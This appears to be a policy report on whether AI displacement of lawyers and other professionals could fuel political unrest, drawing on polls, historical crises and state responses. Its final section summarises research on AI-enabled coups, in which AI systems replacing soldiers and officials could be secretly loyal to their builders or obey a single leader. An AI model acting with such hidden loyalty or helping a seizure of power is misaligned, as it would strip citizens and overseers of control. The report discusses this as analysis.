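Protection probably reduces discontent among the professionals who receive it, because they lose less and can work through an association that governments listen to. It may do little for people trying to enter the profession. A hypothetical law firm with 10 partners and 40 junior lawyers shows why.

The firm earns $20 million a year, pays each junior $150,000 and has $4 million of other costs, which leaves $1 million for each partner. AI then does half of the juniors' work for $1 million a year, and the firm cuts 20 juniors. If unlicensed competitors can sell similar services, they force the firm to cut its fees by 30 per cent. If the law requires a lawyer to approve every document, the firm can keep its fees unchanged.

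| | Before AI | AI with open competition | AI with a licensing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees paid by clients | $20 million | $14 million | $20 million |
| Junior lawyers employed | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Income of each partner | $1 million | $600,000 | $1.2 million |

The licensing rule doubles each partner's income compared with open competition, but saves no junior posts. It might eliminate some, because lower fees could have brought in more clients and work. A rule that required a person to do the work, not just approve it, would protect juniors better. The nurses' veto could have that effect, since a hospital would need the union's consent before replacing any of their work.

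A licensing rule also gives people who fail to enter a profession someone to blame. It is much easier to resent partners whose income rises while the law shields them from competition than thousands of employers who each hire slightly fewer people. In Bangladesh, the 2024 protests began over job quotas that students thought unfair, even though most applicants would still have failed to get a job without the quotas.

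Such resentment could lead aspirants to attack the profession or demand that it admit more people. There is no clear evidence yet that AI has caused either. Aspirants also have a reason to defend the barrier to entry, because many hope to benefit from it later. A law student who has taken on $160,000 of debt to get a licence may not want licensing abolished.

Consumers lose money too, but each loses only a little. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers and 130 million households. If protection raised the average lawyer's income by $10,000 a year and clients paid the whole cost, lawyers would gain $13 billion a year and the average household would lose $100. A bar association will fight hard for that gain, while few people would go to a meeting to save $100. Olson's collective-action problem therefore favours incumbents over their customers.

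That advantage could weaken if the gap in price became obvious. Someone who can get competent legal advice from a chatbot for almost nothing may wonder why a lawyer has to sign it for $500. A politician could then win votes by attacking the professions. In that case professionals would be the target of a populist movement, whereas in the argument about AI and revolution they lead one.

### How parties talk about AI

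Most politicians who talk about AI and work want more AI. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find and classify 5,317 speeches about AI and work, and checked a sample by hand. Even in 2026, such speeches made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

| Response to AI and work | Share of responses mentioned |
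|---|---|
| Encouraging or investing in AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensating people who lose out | 2.3% |

The radical left was the only group of parties that clearly favoured restricting AI. About nine in ten of its speeches that took a position on AI's effects described the technology as a threat to workers. Radical-right parties sounded much like mainstream conservatives and usually described AI as an opportunity. Opposition parties were more critical of AI than governing ones.

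In research on voters, workers threatened by robots moved towards the radical right, as did graduates who felt replaceable, yet radical-right parties mostly support the technology in parliament. They may be winning votes by linking insecurity to immigration or national decline. If so, professionals' anger about AI could strengthen a government that speeds up AI adoption.

The figures suggest that, up to early 2026, parties were not competing to represent people who had lost work to AI. But the speeches don't show what parties do in office, and a subject can matter to voters before parliament spends much time on it.

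### American opinion in 2026

The American public is much more sceptical than most politicians in those parliaments. In February 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years. Garekar reports that nearly two-thirds, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Wooldridge cites another poll in which 66 per cent of voters feared AI.

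Opposition seems too widespread to be a revolt of one class. In Gallup's polls, the share of college-educated workers who feared that technology would make their job obsolete rose from 8 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2023. That was still below the share among workers without a degree, which stayed at about 24 per cent. Battiston and colleagues likewise found in late 2024 that highly skilled people were slightly less pessimistic than others about AI's effect on employment.

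These figures predate the changes of 2026, and differences by income are harder to establish than differences by education. None of the polls isolates people between the 80th and 99th income percentiles. We therefore don't know whether upper-middle earners are now more hostile to AI than everyone else, although the argument about displaced professionals depends on them caring more, or at least acting more.

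### Sanders, Bannon and the midterms

On 15 September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference meant to persuade Congress to act faster to limit AI's effects (Javaid, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*). Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, presents the event as a sign that AI is disrupting traditional alliances. By then the disagreement was no longer simply between the industry and its critics, since some AI company chiefs were calling for a slowdown while President Trump wanted to go faster (CBS News, 2026, *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk about*).

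Neither main speaker had lost a career to AI. Sanders has been in Congress since 1991, and Bannon is a former investment banker with a large media audience. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, writes in The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026) that both men attacked the "corporate oligarchs" behind AI. Their message was not about lawyers or consultants. Reich sees the conference as part of a wider anger at a system people see as rigged against ordinary workers, whose share of national income had fallen to a record low of 52.9 per cent.

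That language might help professionals find allies. A laid-off consultant and a warehouse worker can both resent a billionaire, even if the warehouse worker's pay is rising and the two disagree about almost everything else. In the invented economy of 100 households, both the care workers and the professionals fell further behind the capital owner. But a movement that speaks for average workers may have little interest in restoring $200,000 salaries.

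Sanders has also proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies, payable in stock, to create a public wealth fund. The fund would share the profits of AI without protecting particular jobs. Professionals who want their old careers back could easily quarrel with workers who want a share of the profits over what to demand.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first national test for these groups. Much of the organised money came from the AI industry. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's earliest targets included Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety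 law. Bores, who used to work for the software company Palantir, is a technical professional who turned to politics, but he did not lose his job to AI.

The Democrats' midterm win doesn't show that AI changed many votes. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters had many other reasons to be dissatisfied. Members of both parties were also criticising AI, so a vote for either is hard to interpret. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to check whether votes shifted more in places or occupations more exposed to it, as Frey and colleagues did for robots.

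### Who takes part in campaigns against AI

The most effective local campaigns have opposed data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Opponents blocked or stalled 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Wooldridge. They complain mainly about noise, water and electricity bills, and the environmental activist Erin Brockovich has collected nearly 4,000 such complaints. Some campaigners may be lawyers or programmers worried about automation, but retired people with rising electricity bills have just as much reason to join.

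Most employees who campaign about AI at work are in occupations that already have unions. The nurses and journalists among them are educated professionals, but most are trying to keep jobs they still have. Wooldridge also mentions traditionalist Catholics among the Republican voters who are uneasy about AI. Police in Philadelphia have warned that extremist groups might attack data centres. Such attacks would be a more dangerous form of protest, but the warning is not evidence that unemployed graduates would carry them out.

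The movement of 2026 does not appear to be led by displaced professionals. Its best-known leaders are established politicians and media figures, and its members seem to come from many occupations and income levels. It is hard to be certain without surveys of the jobs and incomes of people who attend its events. Similar surveys showed that Egypt's protesters in 2011 were much more educated than the population as a whole, which was not obvious from their slogans.

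A coalition led by professionals could still form. Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, predicts one in *Preparing for AI Counterrevolution*. He expects old law firms to disappear and graduates with large debts to find no work in their professions. He predicts that those affected would form a "coalition of the harmed" and turn to the government for help. His precedent is the American Progressive movement rather than an armed revolt. The movement's demands led to a federal income tax and stronger laws against monopolies by 1914. Solon considers this a warning, though many of the people he calls harmed would probably welcome such results.

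The historian Richard Hofstadter argued in *The Age of Reform* (1955) that many lawyers, clergymen and professors became leaders of the Progressive movement because they had lost status as industrialists grew enormously rich. They had not necessarily become poorer, but the new fortunes made them less important in their own towns. Cowen expects AI to have a very similar effect on Manhattan lawyers. But when David Thelen examined Wisconsin's politicians in 1969, he found that the Progressives and their conservative opponents came from much the same backgrounds, so loss of status could not explain why some became reformers when others with similar careers did not.

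## How states absorb or survive discontent among the better-off

Even well-organised professionals with allies will fail if the government can buy them off, outlast them or suppress them. Whether losses among the better-off lead to revolution or only to anger may therefore depend on how the state responds, which is the fifth link in the argument.

### The 75 per cent figure

Turchin says that about 75 per cent of past crises like the one he sees in the United States ended in revolution, civil war or both. When he published the figure in 2023, he and his colleagues had identified roughly 300 crises since the Neolithic period and had what he called good data on about 100, according to Salon (2023). The figure appears to rest on those 100. Goldstone notes that Turchin's book has no tables, so readers cannot check from it how he classified each case.

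The historian Daniel Hoyer, Turchin and others have since enlarged the database. In *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (2024), Florian Jehn describes how they consulted experts and searched the literature for periods of high social stress, including some that could have become disasters but did not. They found 250 and dropped 82 for lack of data, leaving 168 from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century.

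The table compares the earlier figures, as summarised in Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025), with Hoyer's figures for almost 200 cases, from *History's crisis detectives* (2024).

| Outcome | Earlier figures | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale internal violence | 75% (revolution or civil war) | Over half (civil war or major uprising) |
| Assassination of a ruler | 40% | About 35% |
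| Loss of the state or its territory | 60% (the state ended) | Almost 40% (lost territory or collapsed) |

The categories differ, but the risks seem to have fallen as the sample grew, perhaps partly because of missing evidence. In the first nine records of Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, the public version of the data, the researchers infer a civil war in one case, rule it out in three and appear to mark it as unknown in five. Most of the nine are ancient American societies with few written records, so they are not typical. Still, counting the unknown cases as peaceful gives a civil war rate of 11 per cent for these records, while leaving them out gives 25 per cent.

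How the cases were chosen matters more. Goldstone explains that Turchin and Hoyer drew them from countries that had already entered a crisis. Suppose 300 societies had too many aspirants, and 75 of them broke down. If historians recorded all 75 breakdowns but only 25 of the 225 societies that avoided one, the database would show a 75 per cent risk when the true risk was 25 per cent. The researchers looked for societies that avoided a breakdown, but a crisis that ends without one leaves less evidence.

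The database also counts any attempt to overthrow a government through mass mobilisation as a revolution, whether or not it succeeds. Under this report's definition, some of these were failed revolts.

Turchin also co-wrote the main study of the larger sample, *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025). The study concludes that there is no typical crisis and that the consequences are largely unpredictable. An average can still be informative when single cases are unpredictable, but an average over Bronze Age kingdoms and early modern empires is weak evidence about a rich democracy.

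Jehn reports that reform followed 65 per cent of crises with an attempted revolution and 23 per cent of those without one. The uprisings may have pushed governments to reform, or government weakness may have led to both the uprisings and the reforms. The severity of a crisis did not predict how much reform followed.

### Chartist Britain and the New Deal

In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) picked four of the 168 cases in which a society under stress avoided the worst outcomes. They argue that in Britain, industrial workers were poor, university enrolment was rising and politicians were divided, but the state had enough money and elite support to pass reforms.

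Hoyer and colleagues date the British crisis from 1819 to 1838 and say Parliament then largely met the demands of the Chartists, who wanted votes for all men. This overstates the government's concessions. Chartism only became a national movement in 1838, and Parliament rejected its petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848. The reform of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns, but Parliament did not extend it to all men until 1918. Hoyer and colleagues also count the Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to help the unemployed, although it pushed many of them into workhouses and became one of the Chartists' grievances.

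The earlier reform of 1832 probably did more to keep the better-off loyal, because it gave the vote to middle-class householders. When the Chartists held a mass meeting in London in April 1848, tens of thousands of volunteers, many of them middle-class, enrolled as special constables to keep order. In Paris two months earlier, much of the National Guard, a largely middle-class militia, had refused to defend King Louis-Philippe, and he abdicated. Most of the guardsmen could not vote, because only about 250,000 Frenchmen had that right. The comparison suggests that giving the middle class a share of power can keep it on the government's side, though the British middle class had not suffered the kind of losses that AI might cause.

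Hoyer and colleagues study the United States from 1914 to 1939. The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression, included public works, old-age pensions, unemployment insurance and the right to bargain collectively. But the researchers' own figures show workers' relative pay rising from the start of the century and unrest falling sharply after the First World War. The New Deal may have kept the country calm during the Depression, but it came too late to cause the earlier improvement.

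Most of the New Deal was for workers, but some of it reached educated people. The government's arts programmes employed about 40,000 writers, musicians, actors and artists at their peak, and another programme paid students for part-time work so they could stay in education. These jobs were temporary and badly paid by professional standards, but they let people work in their own field, which a cash benefit would not have done.

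The four cases cannot show that reform prevented revolution, because the researchers chose them for their mild outcomes. One is Russia under Alexander II, who freed the serfs in 1861. Many landowners could not adapt, and the number of gentry-owned estates fell by 8.4 per cent between 1862 and 1877. Impoverished nobles and educated radicals belonged to the movement that assassinated Alexander in 1881, so a reform that helps the poor can create enemies among the better-off. A larger revolution followed in 1917.

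### Why rich democracies have rarely fallen

The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi offered stronger evidence about countries like today's United States in a 1997 article. They found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country with income per head above $6,055 in 1985 prices, Argentina's level in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level. Of the 69 democracies in poorer countries, 39 fell.

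If every year were independent, 736 years without a collapse would still be consistent with an annual risk of up to about 0.4 per cent, though the true risk could be much lower. At 0.4 per cent, a democracy would have an 18 per cent chance of falling within 50 years (1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18).

Przeworski later argued that democracy survives in rich countries because people there have more to lose. The losers of an election still live comfortably, and fighting for power would put that comfort at risk. AI could weaken this restraint for professionals who lose their careers, but average income might rise at the same time and move the country further above the income levels at which democracies are vulnerable.

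Recent research gives less reason for confidence, partly because democracies now fail without coups, as elected leaders gradually weaken courts, the press and electoral rules. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although its income was well above Argentina's in 1975. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes found in a 2025 study that economic inequality was one of the strongest predictors of such erosion, and that even rich, long-established democracies were vulnerable if very unequal. Daniel Treisman, who is less worried, argued in 2023 that recent breakdowns had happened mostly in poorer and newer democracies, as past experience would predict.

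Rau and Stokes's finding has unclear implications for AI, because the Gini coefficient in the invented economy of 100 households would rise only from 0.48 to 0.49. The narrower income gap lower down would nearly cancel the wider one at the top. An elected leader can also end a country's democracy without a revolution, and angry professionals might help by voting for one who promises to restore their position.

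### An older population

Rich countries have older populations, which is another reason to expect less revolt there. Young adults are more likely to join uprisings, and they usually have fewer dependants and less property. Henrik Urdal found that the risk of armed conflict was about 150 per cent higher where people aged 15 to 24 made up 35 per cent of adults than where they made up about 17 per cent, as in most rich countries.

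Turchin accepts that the youth bulge in the United States has passed. People in their twenties were about 18 per cent of the population in 1980 and about 13.5 per cent in 2020. His stress formula calculates mass mobilisation potential by multiplying by this share, so the change alone would reduce that potential by a quarter.

An ageing population protects states only partly from unrest, because AI seems to have hurt people in their early twenties most. They are a smaller share of the population than they were, but they still number in the millions. Ageing also makes discontent more expensive to deal with, since governments have to pay for more pensions and health care before they can offer anything to displaced professionals.

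### Public jobs, and fewer aspirants

A government can hire the graduates whom private employers no longer want. Timothy Heath, a RAND Corporation researcher, points out in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that China uses state employment to improve political stability. He warns that such jobs are expensive and may encourage even more people to seek elite positions.

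In the 1960s Egypt's government promised a job to every university graduate, but it could not create posts fast enough, and by the 1990s graduates were waiting about a decade for one. The promise probably raised expectations that the state later disappointed.

American universities award about two million bachelor's degrees a year. If the government hired one in ten of these graduates every year, at $90,000 each in pay and benefits, the first year's hires would cost $18 billion. If everyone stayed for ten years, the government would eventually employ two million of them, about as many people as already work in the federal civil service, at a cost of $180 billion a year. AI might be able to do much of their work too, so taxpayers could reasonably ask why the government was hiring them.

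Limiting the number of aspirants costs much less. Heath notes that China has restricted access to universities and academic high schools, despite fierce resistance from parents. Hoyer and colleagues think that stricter admissions at leading American universities in the 1920s reduced elite overproduction, though the universities largely excluded people by class and ethnicity. Removing a way to advance can create the grievance it is meant to prevent, as the Qing court found when it abolished the civil service exam.

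### Compensation and redistribution

Compensation is easiest when the government can identify the losers, as Japan could when it replaced the samurai's stipends with bonds. Losses caused by AI are harder to identify, because a graduate who was never hired cannot show that she would have become a partner, and a sacked consultant might have lost his job anyway.

The United States has tried wage insurance for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in 2024 that the scheme helped people return to work and roughly paid for itself. But it covered only people whose new jobs paid $50,000 or less. A lawyer whose pay fell from $200,000 to $60,000 would have received nothing. Paying half of that $140,000 loss would cost $70,000 a year, or $70 billion a year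 for a million people in the same position.

Many voters would object to making a cleaner on $30,000 help pay for someone who still earned twice as much. President Biden's plan to cancel some student debt, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to cost about $400 billion, faced similar complaints before the Supreme Court struck it down in 2023.

A basic income would do little for professionals. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, more than the federal income tax raises, but would replace only 6 per cent of a $200,000 salary. It would do more for people on low pay, so redistribution might calm politics mainly by leaving angry professionals with fewer allies.

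### What falling professional pay does to tax revenue

Governments would have to fund these measures just as high earners were paying less tax. According to the Internal Revenue Service, the top 10 per cent of US taxpayers paid about 72 per cent of federal income tax in 2022. The top 1 per cent paid about 40 per cent, so people between the 90th and 99th percentiles paid about 32 per cent. Income tax provides roughly half of federal revenue, and payroll taxes about a third.

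Suppose a single lawyer earns $200,000 in 2026. She and her employer together pay about $65,000 in federal income and payroll taxes. If she loses her job and finds another that pays $60,000, the total falls to about $14,000, so the government loses about $51,000 a year. A pay cut in her current job would reduce payroll tax revenue less, because most of that tax applies only to the first $184,500 of pay.

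But her employer saves about $214,000, including its payroll tax, and that money can still be taxed. The table shows roughly how much federal tax the government would collect on it, depending on who gets it.

| Who gets the saving | Tax on the saving | Tax on her new job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (she keeps her job) | – | – | $65,000 |
| Law-firm partners in the top tax bracket | $86,000 | $14,000 | $100,000 |
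| A company that pays 21% tax on profits | $45,000 | $14,000 | $59,000 |
| Households, through lower prices | none | $14,000 | $14,000 |

The government could therefore gain revenue if partners kept the money, but would lose most of the revenue if competition forced firms to pass the saving on to customers. It could also lose a lot if the money went to an AI company, which can deduct the cost of its computers from its taxable profits. The shortage of revenue is partly a political problem, because a government that can tax the profits from AI may be able to afford help for the people AI displaces. The US government could also borrow, but its debt to the public already roughly equals a year's gross domestic product (GDP).

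Heath doubts that governments can tax the wealthy enough, because rich people have usually had the power to stop them. The New Deal suggests that they can't always do so, since Roosevelt raised the top rate of income tax to 79 per cent in 1936. But the people who own AI companies may be richer than the wealthy of the 1930s and better able to move their money.

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which a few people own the technology for mass production and control policy. Replacing their skilled staff with AI cuts costs but also removes the middle class that buys many of their products. The owners therefore have a reason to accept higher taxes on profits to fund a basic income, though they can instead restrict AI to preserve skilled jobs.

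People in the model buy one of each good in a fixed order, starting with necessities. Suppose each worker earns 10, each good costs 1 and half the price is profit. If the government taxes profits at rate *t* and shares out the money equally, each worker can buy

10 ÷ (1 − 0.5*t*)

goods. The maker of the twelfth good would want a tax of about 33 per cent, just enough for workers to afford it. The maker of the sixteenth would need 75 per cent. If the government can collect no more than 50 per cent, workers can buy only 13 goods, so the second owner would rather restrict AI.

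Some owners in this model protect the middle class because they need customers, even though nobody threatens revolt. But if owners can lobby over the tax rate, those who make necessities outbid the others and keep the rate at zero, since people will buy their products anyway.

### Repression

Governments can also suppress protest, as Britain did when soldiers fired on Chartists at Newport in 1839. Suppression can take little effort if the people with weapons stay loyal. Goldstone repeats Turchin's comparison of Russia in 2011, Belarus in 2020 and Ukraine in 2014. All three had mass protests, but only Ukraine's president lost power, because wealthy businessmen and members of parliament went over to the opposition and the army and officials were divided.

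A state that represses professionals risks losing skills it needs. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey dismissed more than 125,000 public employees, including thousands of judges, teachers and academics. The government survived, but lost experienced staff. Professionals can also emigrate, as many programmers did from Belarus after 2020, and the state then loses their tax revenue too.

Heath thinks liberal democracies may be especially vulnerable to AI because they are less willing to use force against surplus elites. Przeworski and Limongi's findings suggest the opposite for rich democracies, which can usually rely on elections and courts instead of force.

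### If governments need fewer people

AI could change this balance by making governments less dependent on the people they govern. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made this argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He said Western states had treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, since countries that educated people and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies.

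If machines did the work and the fighting, protest would be almost the only power people had left. Duvenaud thinks a state could not tolerate today's level of civil disobedience if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job, so it would restrict their freedom. Unemployed people would have less to lose by protesting, but the state would also lose less by repressing them, because it would no longer need them to move around and work.

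Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, although Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later disputed that oil was the cause. Kuwait and Qatar have nevertheless given their citizens well-paid public jobs and generous benefits, which suggests that a government that does not depend on its people's taxes may still keep them comfortable, at least while money is plentiful. But these states still need people to serve as police and soldiers, so they do not show what a government would do if it could replace police and soldiers too.

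Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden examined that possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that took over their work might obey a single leader or be secretly loyal to whoever built them. The danger would then come from a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company, rather than from professionals who had lost their jobs.

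If they are right, AI could make revolution less likely and rule by a small group easier. The French and Russian monarchies fell after soldiers stopped obeying, and machines programmed to obey would not change sides because of personal ties to the protesters. Insiders already remove far more dictators than uprisings do, and with AI they would need fewer accomplices.

The order in which AI replaces people therefore matters. AI can already do much of a junior lawyer's work, while governments still rely on human soldiers and police. If professionals lose their careers well before governments automate their armies and police forces, many educated people could be angry while the government still depends on troops who might refuse to act against them. If governments automate their security forces first, or at about the same time, that situation may never arise.
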